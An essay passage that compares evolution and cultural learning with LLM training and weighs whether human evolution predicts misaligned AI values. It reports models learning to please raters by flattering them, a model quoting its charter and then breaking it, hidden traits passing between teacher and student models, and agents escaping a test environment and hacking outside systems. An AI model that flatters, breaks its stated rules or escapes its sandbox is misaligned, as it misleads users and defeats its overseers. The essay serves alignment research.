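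Some of what guides a model sits outside its main weights. LoRA keeps its added weights separate, and a developer can remove them, although they are useless without the model they were made for. Lin also distinguishes the weights from the prompt and from external memory such as a database. *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers* (2025) applies this distinction to biology, comparing changes to the weights to evolution and learning from a prompt to plasticity, an organism's capacity to adapt within its lifetime.

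Treating the weights as genes and the prompt as culture is closer to the human arrangement. A page of instructions about honesty can pass from one model to another, and a user can delete it without changing either model's weights. The model also has much fuller access to a prompt than to its training text. Patel estimates that each prompt token takes up 320 kilobytes of temporary storage, about 35 million times the 0.07 bits stored in the weights per training token. But this division puts both pretraining and fine-tuning on the genetic side, and it is hard to see why learning from millions of example conversations should count as evolution when reading one in a prompt does not.

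### Selection and gradient descent

Natural selection needs individuals that differ. In the simplest case, which the evolutionary biologist Frank (2025), in *The Price Equation Reveals a Universal Force–Metric–Bias Law*, discusses, the change it causes in the average value of a trait is

change in average = slope × variance

where the slope measures how much reproductive success rises with the trait. If the slope is 0.02 and the variance 4, the average rises by 0.08 in a generation (assuming that offspring fully inherit the trait). If everyone is the same, the variance is zero and nothing happens, however useful a change would be.

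Gradient descent, the method used to train nearly all language models, needs only one model and doesn't select among competing ones. For each weight, it calculates whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, then adjusts all the weights together in the direction that lowers it.

Frank derives both evolution and training from one equation, which splits any change in an average into the part caused by some types becoming more common and the part caused by the types themselves changing. As the variation in a population shrinks towards zero, the slope across the population becomes the gradient at a single point. He presents this as a way of describing change, not as an empirical hypothesis, so it can't show that evolution and training work alike in practice. In nature, existing variation determines which changes can happen quickly, while in an algorithm the designer chooses how to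 scale the steps.

Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2021), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, prove something more specific. Take one network and add a small random number, with variance σ², to every weight. Keep the change if the loss falls. If the loss rises, keep it with a probability that shrinks as the rise gets larger, at a rate set by a strictness *k*. Then repeat. For very small mutations, the average movement of each weight is

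average step = −(kσ²/2) × slope of the loss

This is gradient descent with a learning rate of kσ²/2. With one weight, uphill and downhill mutations are equally common. All the downhill mutations survive, but an uphill mutation of size ε survives with a probability of about 1 − k × slope × ε. Slightly fewer uphill mutations therefore survive, so the average moves downhill.

Whitelam and colleagues checked the result on networks small enough to run many times. When a network with 90 weights learned to reproduce a sine curve, individual runs fluctuated, but the average of 1,000 runs followed gradient descent closely. The proof applies to a single network undergoing tiny mutations. They say that more complicated schemes, such as those where populations of networks communicate or mutations change a network's structure, do not reduce to simple gradient descent.

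Even where the proof holds, it assumes that both methods lower the same fixed loss. Human evolution had no such loss, because how many copies a gene variant leaves depends on what other people are doing. For example, a trusting disposition does well among honest neighbours and badly among cheats, and as it spreads it can make cheating more profitable. Training changes a base model's weights to predict text better, and a fine-tuned model's weights to score better on something the developer chose. Random mutation and selection for predicting the same text would also produce a text predictor, with no more tendency to reproduce than the first. The two methods can be interchangeable for reaching a given goal, but the goal has more influence than the method on which values result.

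Developers can now try something like selection directly on language models. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) were the first to use evolution strategies to fine-tune every weight in models with billions of weights. The algorithm makes copies of a model with random changes to every weight, scores each copy, and moves the original towards the changes that scored well. Hoy and colleagues compared evolution strategies, using 30 copies at a time, with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, on four tasks. After 100 steps, evolution strategies scored 75.1 per cent on number puzzles against GRPO's 74.5, and 72.4 against 68.8 on mathematics. Evolution strategies trailed on chemistry, 68.1 to 74.9, but overtook GRPO with 300 steps.

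The weights told a different story. When the researchers trained the model on the tasks one after another, evolution strategies moved the weights 87 to 107 times as far as GRPO did. Most of that movement was noise. If α is the step size, *d* the number of weights, *T* the number of steps and *N* the number of copies, a purely random walk would cover a distance of

√(α²dT/N)

With α = 0.00075, 4 billion weights, 100 steps and 30 copies, this comes to 87, almost exactly the value the researchers measured after the first task. Genetic drift is also faster in smaller populations.

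Those random changes had side effects. Training on mathematics altered the model's chemistry answers far more under evolution strategies than under GRPO (a KL divergence of 0.62 against 0.01), although the size of such effects varied a lot between runs. By the end, general knowledge scores had fallen from 77.5 to 73.8 per cent under evolution strategies and risen slightly under GRPO, while evolution strategies did better at following instructions. None of these tests measured values, but a reward covers only a few of the things a model does, and two methods that achieve the same reward can evidently produce models that differ in their other behaviour.

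Evolution strategies still differ from natural selection, because the altered copies last for one step and have no descendants. The goal also differs slightly from that of ordinary reinforcement learning. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) defines it as the average reward of the altered copies, which favours weights that still work after small random changes. Scoring a whole copy can be useful, however. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) is about training models to judge their own knowledge, a kind of honesty that is awkward to teach from single examples because the score has to compare the model's answer to a question with its answer about whether it knows.

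Ordinary training involves some selection too. For supervised fine-tuning of the larger Olmo, the team tried four learning rates, compared the resulting models on tests and informal questions, and averaged the weights of two of them. But choosing the best of four conveys only 2 bits of information, and nearly all of what the four models had learned came from gradient descent.

### The learner's part

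A girl on Yasawa can influence what she learns. She can ask a wise woman instead of her aunt, notice that her aunt ignores her own advice, or reject a taboo and eat eel. Olmo had no comparable choice about its training data, which its developers selected. Ettinger and colleagues removed examples that mentioned other developers' models, and reasoning with too many Chinese characters or signs of Chinese political values. After finding that one role-play character appeared 1,284 times in a set of 57,819 conversations, they limited each character to ten appearances. They also wrote 290 prompts to teach Olmo its identity.

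Olmo's preference data has a sort of prestige bias. For the reasoning models, the preferred answer in a pair generally came from a Qwen model with 32 billion weights and the rejected one from a Qwen model with 0.6 billion. The data favored an answer because of its source, much as villagers trust advice because it comes from a respected healer. But the researchers decided which source to favor, and Olmo had no way to choose a different one.

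Children don't choose their relatives, and schools decide most of what pupils read, so children differ less from models in this respect than adults do. But even a small child can doubt what she hears, whereas in pretraining and supervised training every example pushes on the weights. The push towards the next token in the text is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave that token. A token given a probability of 99 per cent gets a push of 0.01, and one given 10 per cent gets 0.9. Surprising text therefore gets the largest push, while a sceptic would discount claims that conflict with what she already believes.

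Reinforcement learning gives the model a larger part in its own training, because it learns from its own attempts. Olmo wrote eight answers to each question, and training compared each answer's reward with the average of the eight. If right answers earn 1, wrong answers earn 0 and three of the eight are right, the average is 0.375, so each right answer counts for 0.625 and each wrong one for −0.375. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model has nothing to learn from them, so the team's algorithm discarded the group. For the smaller model, the team also removed questions that it already got right more than 62.5 per cent of the time. What Olmo could already do therefore affected what it learned next, as is true of a child learning to climb.

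Lin also describes systems in which a model's output can run a search or operate software, and the result becomes part of the next prompt. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) describes deployed models that keep learning after training by adapting to new inputs and to feedback from their surroundings. A model that learns this way does more than imitate documents, so the objection that models only absorb what people have written is out of date.

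Developers still set the tasks and the rewards. For open-ended conversation, Olmo's reward was a score between 0 and 1 that another language model gave each answer. If Olmo advises a woman to lie to her grandmother, the score may drop, but no grandmother is hurt and no family trusts Olmo less next time. The closest Olmo can come to refusing a lesson is never producing the answer that would earn the reward. A girl who rejects a taboo can also argue with the people who taught it to her and bring up her own daughter without it.

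### Scoring the comparison

The table compares pretraining with genetic inheritance and fine-tuning with cultural learning, except where it mentions other parts of the system.

| Correspondence | In people | In models | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from others | Teaching, imitation and other social learning | Human text, then example answers | Present |
| The earlier process affects the later one | Inherited dispositions guide learning | Base models affect the results of fine-tuning, especially where its examples leave gaps | Present |
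| The later process changes the earlier one | Culture alters selection on genes | Only through later models | Partial |
| A small channel followed by a large one | Under 1 GB of DNA, then a lifetime of culture | Trillions of tokens, then under 1 per cent as many | Absent (reversed) |
| A bottleneck between generations | The genome | Training code, but developers can also copy all the weights | Partial |
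| Separate storage | DNA, and memories or writing | One set of weights for both stages; prompts are separate | Absent |
| Selection among variants | Many individuals over many generations | A few candidate models, or temporary altered copies | Partial |
| The same measure of success | Surviving offspring for genes, adoption by other people for culture | Prediction error, then scores the developer chooses | Absent |
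| A learner who influences what it learns | Choosing teachers, doubting, refusing | Learning from its own attempts at tasks the developer sets | Partial |

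## Does human evolution predict that AI values will go wrong?

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025, the AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use human evolution as a warning. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, yet their descendants use contraception. They argue that AI developers should likewise expect systems whose goals differ from those that training was meant to instil. Training differs from inheritance in many ways, but the warning could still be sound if the two share whatever caused the mismatch in people.

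### The argument from contraception

*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the book's online supplement, sets out most of the reasoning. The argument depends on five claims:

1. Selection favoured one result, the passing on of genes.
2. It produced people who desired other things, such as sweet food, sex and friendship, which usually led to that result where their ancestors lived.
3. When people became more capable and invented new technology, those desires stopped leading so reliably to reproduction.
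4. Training an AI also strengthens whatever improves its measured behaviour, whether or not this matches what the developer intended.
5. An AI far more capable than people would therefore pursue unintended aims, with disastrous results.

The best-supported claim is that selection works through substitutes, or proxies. A squirrel with an urge to bury nuts doesn't need to understand winter, food and mating, as it would if it stored nuts in order to pass on its genes. Page (2026), in *What AI progress teaches us about human psychology*, adds that calculating how every action affects reproduction would be far too demanding for any nervous system. Yudkowsky noted in an earlier essay, *Thou Art Godshatter*, that people had no explicit concept of genetic fitness before the twentieth century. They also have no inborn disgust at condoms.

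Yudkowsky and Soares use flattery as one of their examples from AI. If raters reward answers they like, their ratings are consistent with both a model that tries to help people and one that tries to please them. Yudkowsky and Soares think current models have mostly learned to please.

As Carlsmith (2025) explains in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, an AI's unintended aims lead to disaster only if the world it most wants is nearly worthless to people and it is powerful enough to bring that world about. Human use of contraception isn't evidence that either condition will hold for AI.

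Some critics doubt that humans are a case of failed alignment. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* measures success by the number of copies of genes, and by that measure humans have succeeded, since there are now more than eight billion people. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* adds that most people want a future with many people like themselves. This is close to wanting their genes to spread, because selection acts on inherited traits, whatever molecule carries them. Soares had answered a similar objection in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, where he asked whether parents who love their children really care that those children have genomes.

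Both sides have a point, since there are more people than ever, but few have as many children as they could. An AI that pursued its developers' aims the way people pursue having children would often do what they wanted, but would stop whenever it preferred something else.

### Why do people have fewer children?

Econlib (2010) quotes the writer Robert Wright's version of the usual evolutionary explanation for contraception. Selection made people love sex, and then love the babies that resulted, without giving them an overwhelming wish for babies beforehand. Contraception then let people have sex without having babies. On this account, the drives stayed the same, but in a new environment they no longer led as reliably to reproduction.

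Better contraception probably reduced births. *Demography and destiny* argues that new methods, such as intrauterine devices and vasectomy, made it easier for people to find one that suited them. But contraception can't be the whole explanation, because it doesn't explain why people want small families. As Econlib points out, the American government issued condoms to a generation of soldiers during the Second World War, and the baby boom followed. Births in France began to fall in the late eighteenth century, long before the pill. People also limited their families through infanticide and neglect, and foragers have tended to have fewer children than farmers, whose children are useful workers.

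Dual inheritance theory offers two cultural explanations, one of which is prestige bias. People who postpone having children in order to study are more likely to become teachers or managers, whom others then copy. Suppose 10 per cent of adults want and have two children, and the rest want and have four. Only about 5 per cent of the next generation will have parents who wanted two, so the small-family ideal would decline if children learned it only from their parents. But suppose half of the admired adults outside the family have two children. The ideal will spread if more than about 11 per cent of children copy those adults instead of their parents. If 30 per cent do, its share will rise from 10 to 19 per cent in one generation. A gene variant that halved the number of children its carriers had could not spread this way, because children inherit genes only from their parents.

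The other explanation is that people lose contact with relatives, who have a genetic interest in births in the family that friends don't share. Suppose that when a woman talks about having a child, relatives encourage her in 60 per cent of conversations and friends in 20 per cent. If four-fifths of these conversations are with relatives, she hears encouragement in 52 per cent of them overall. If she moves to a city and only a fifth are with relatives, the figure falls to 28 per cent, even though nobody's views have changed. Her children then grow up in a place where small families are more normal.

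There is good evidence that culture affects family size, such as the differences in fertility choices across Switzerland's language border. Econlib describes the economist Robin Hanson's view that people, especially the young and single, try to gain status by "saving the world", which gives them a reason to put off having children. But none of this isolates the effect of prestige or contact with relatives. Schooling, women's wages and child mortality also changed while birth rates were falling, and each could affect how many children people want.

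The cultural account also doesn't entirely replace the idea of a misfire. A disposition to copy successful people presumably spread because it usually helped those who had it. If it now leads people to copy those with few children, the failing proxy is a way of learning, not a desire as in Wright's account. If an AI model's fixed desires misfire, developers should test the finished model in unfamiliar situations. If learning leads the model astray, they also have to watch what it and its successors learn after release, and from which people and models.

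### Did evolution train people?

Quintin Pope thinks the comparison fails for a more basic reason. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) is mainly about whether AI abilities will suddenly leap ahead, but in it Pope also argues that evolution set up the brain's learning rules and rewards, and that each person's values then form through learning. A woman who uses contraception did her learning in the modern world, rather than learning as an ancient forager and then moving to a modern city. In Pope's terms, ancient and modern people are different training runs, so a difference between them is poor evidence of how one trained system will behave in a new situation.

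Developers can also inspect a model during training and change what it learns next, whereas evolution could not change what a person was learning, even when the behaviour reduced their reproductive success.

Pope's other objection is that humans learn far faster than they evolve, while AI training has no comparable imbalance, because developers spend most of their computing power on training one large model directly. He estimates that a human brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in 20 years, at two a second, while evolution takes a single step. In most animals, nearly everything an individual learns is lost when it dies. But even if human culture preserves only a ten-thousandth of what each generation learns, it accumulates information about 100,000 times faster than genes do. So once people could pass on what they learned, their abilities grew far faster than selection could respond. Pope's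 estimate assumes that a brain update is worth at least as much as a generation of selection, which nobody has measured, but his conclusion would hold even if the ratio were much smaller.

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* likewise compares the genome to a model's architecture and training settings, not to its trained weights. Developers would probably fail to specify a model's values through its architecture alone, but nobody is trying to do that.

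Defenders of the comparison can address these objections by comparing the AI industry to evolution, training code to genes, and a model's weights to a brain. New models often start from random weights, learn from text that earlier generations left behind, and take lessons from older models, much as children learn from parents. In this version, code influences values as indirectly as genes do. But Pope's main point still holds, because developers also choose the text and the rewards, while genes don't choose what a child reads.

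Yudkowsky and Soares accept that gradient descent differs from natural selection, but argue in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* that the difference makes the problem worse. The human genome is too small to hold a complete guide to when lying is advantageous. Real honesty was a simpler way to make people look honest, so selection sometimes produced it. Gradient descent can store a huge number of separate conversational patterns, so a model might learn to sound honest in each kind of conversation without any general commitment to honesty. They add that a model can predict what drunk people will say without becoming drunk.

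The results from models are mixed on this point. In experiments by Tice and colleagues, stories about well-behaved AI greatly improved behaviour in situations that the stories didn't cover. If good behaviour were only a collection of separate patterns, it should carry over badly to new situations. But a model that Baines and colleagues trained could quote its charter word for word and then break it.

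The worry doesn't depend on an analogy with evolution, as a commenter on *The Evolution Argument Sucks* points out. Developers can see that a large system scores well in training without knowing how it does so, so they can't be confident about what it will do elsewhere. Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, describes a similar claim as one of the book's core arguments. In the dispatcher experiments of Baines and colleagues, models that had learned from the same ambiguous examples went on to follow different motives, which is direct evidence for the claim.

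Pope is more worried about models that refine their own training data, because the feedback could move them away from human values. In 2023 he considered the risk manageable. Developers have since made much more use of model-written data, and the goblins that spread through OpenAI's models are a harmless example of this kind of feedback.

### Do safe motives have to be human?

Carlsmith, who wrote his essay shortly before joining Anthropic, doubts that training will produce such strange motives. Selection couldn't attach people's desires to the concept of genetic fitness, because they had no such concept. Pretraining, by contrast, gives a model concepts such as honesty and helpfulness before developers try to influence its motives. Carlsmith acknowledges that a model can understand honesty without being honest, but developers can at least aim for a concept the model already has. If training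 does produce strange motives, he thinks this would be dangerous but not necessarily fatal.

Carlsmith's main argument is that the danger from flawed values depends on what an AI is built to do. If developers built an AI to pursue its own long-term goals with almost unlimited power, even small flaws in its values could be ruinous. But they could aim for one that follows instructions and refuses to deceive people, escape or seize control. Its reasons for refusing need not resemble human ones, as long as it refuses whenever it has a real chance to do these things. He compares this with image classifiers, which make mistakes no person would make but are still reliable enough to use.

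However, a model might have to refuse very reliably. If it has 1,000 real opportunities to go rogue and independently refuses each with a probability of 99.9 per cent, the chance that it refuses them all is only 37 per cent. If the probability of each refusal is 99.999 per cent, that chance rises to 99 per cent. So a few odd motives may be tolerable in a system whose failures people can correct, but much less so where one failure would be irreversible.

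Carlsmith admits that an AI with a long-term aim might find a harmful way to pursue it that its scruples don't rule out, and that strange motives make behaviour harder to predict. As of November 2025, he had not seen an especially worrying case of a model going rogue in pursuit of a strange goal. Page describes an incident in which OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face's systems. An AI could do this without having a strange goal, but it is the kind of action Carlsmith wants models to refuse.

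Evolution has also partly succeeded in giving animals rewards that help them survive and reproduce. Genes can't direct an animal from moment to moment, but they build the circuits that make some things rewarding and others unpleasant. Animals with badly wrong rewards mostly died without offspring, so those alive today generally seek food, avoid predators and find mates. David Ackley and Michael Littman simulated this process in 1991, using creatures with one network that chose actions and another that evaluated how well the creature was doing. Genes fixed the evaluation network, and its output trained the action network during the creature's life. Creatures with a bad evaluation network steadily learned harmful behaviour, such as approaching predators, and selection took many generations to produce good ones.

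One lesson from evolution might be to give an AI many specific motives that restrain one another, as fear stops a hungry gazelle from grazing beside a lion. But the way evolution produced such motives is a poor model for AI safety, because it relied on vast numbers of deaths, and the animals alive today descend only from those that survived to reproduce. Developers can discard a model that fails a test, but they couldn't discard one after people had lost control of it.

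Animal breeding is a closer comparison, since breeders, like developers, decide what to select for. Thousands of years of living with people and being bred by them made dogs much safer companions than wolves. But we can infer little from a dog's devotion to its owner about what it would do if it were far more intelligent and powerful than its owner.

### Raising a model like a child

Human development suggests a different approach. In *From Model Training to Model Raising*, Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025) argue that developers now teach skills first and add values afterwards, which they compare to "putting lipstick on a pig". They want the training text to include values from the first token, so that it would be hard for a model to use its knowledge without them.

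They would rewrite the text as the experience of a single "I". The model would get a narrator who says they are reading *Moby Dick* today, instead of the bare text of the book. Lessons would come through conversations with teachers and relatives, such as a grandfather who explains forestry and also why people should care for a forest. These lessons would come in a deliberate order, starting with simple definitions of honesty, then historical examples of corruption, and later hard dilemmas in medicine or law. An existing model would do the rewriting, because there is too much text for people to rewrite by hand.

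This proposal includes no experiments, and it acknowledges some difficulties. Developers would have to choose values at the start, and customers might dislike a model that they couldn't easily adapt. Using one model to teach another also carries a risk that the proposal doesn't discuss. The proposal predicts that the teacher will behave well because nobody would be trying to manipulate it, but Cloud and colleagues found that a teacher can pass on traits through data that seem unrelated to them.

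Yudkowsky and Soares reject the comparison with children in *Human Values Are Contingent*. They suggest that people feel sympathy partly because human brains work out what others feel by using themselves as a template. An AI reading about a stubbed toe has no toes or pain of its own to use in this way. They agree that culture helped form human values, and credit Christian universalism with helping to end most slavery, but they argue that culture had these effects because of the particular brains it acted on.

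Dual inheritance theorists would agree that culture and inherited psychology work together. Heyes would expect less of that psychology to be inherited, though she too thinks people are born unusually sensitive to approval. Language models have learned to follow many norms without any such inheritance, so inherited psychology evidently isn't necessary for ordinary good behaviour. It may still affect whether people keep a norm when breaking it would benefit them.

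Some researchers would try to give AI the innate drives it lacks. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* starts from human social and moral drives and asks what code could give a future brain-like AI good motives. The reasoning is that if people can bring about a good future, so could an AI that was sufficiently like them. How to write such code is still an unsolved problem.

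Human values may depend more on language than on special drives. On this account, people learn what "fair" and "loyal" mean largely from what others say, and learn to connect those words with approval or blame. Approval can then spread between ideas that people often hear together. This could explain why repetitive propaganda works, and why someone's view on one political question often predicts their view on an unrelated one.

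If this is right, a language model that learns from the same writing should acquire similar concepts, and the harder task is getting the model to act on them. Liu and colleagues found that different models represent values in similar ways internally, which fits this account, though the account is still speculative for people. Studying deaf children whose parents don't sign would be a good test of Heyes's theory and could test this account too. If these children develop a strong sense of fairness with little access to language, language can't be the main source of it.

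### Which advice depends on the comparison?

Tice and colleagues tested the advice to put good examples into pretraining text, so it no longer has to depend on an analogy with childhood. But their results don't support starting with the first token, because documents added near the end worked almost as well. The advice to use a first-person narrator and to order the lessons carefully is still based on how children grow up.

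Carlsmith's advice to train for refusals rests mostly on how current models behave. Much stronger models may behave differently, and human evolution offers little evidence about whether they will. The proposals for human-like social drives and for many competing motives have more to do with biology. They may be good ideas, but their success in animals is weak evidence that they would work in a system that learns by gradient descent.

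Yudkowsky and Soares recommend that people stop trying to build superintelligence. Experiments on models support part of their case, since they show that training can shape a model's behaviour without determining its motives. But neither those experiments nor the example of human contraception shows that the resulting aims would be worthless to people, or that developers would notice too late. Someone who accepts Pope's objections could still favour stopping, on the grounds that nobody knows how to test a system that might be able to take control.

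Dual inheritance theory adds a reason to monitor what models learn from one another, and the experiments on hidden traits now directly support such monitoring. Experiments could also provide direct support for the advice on raising models. Researchers could train several small models on the same facts and moral lessons, varying only the narrator and the order, and then give each a few examples that reward dishonesty. If the models with a childlike education stayed honest for longer, developers would have a reason to use it that didn't depend on the comparison with children.
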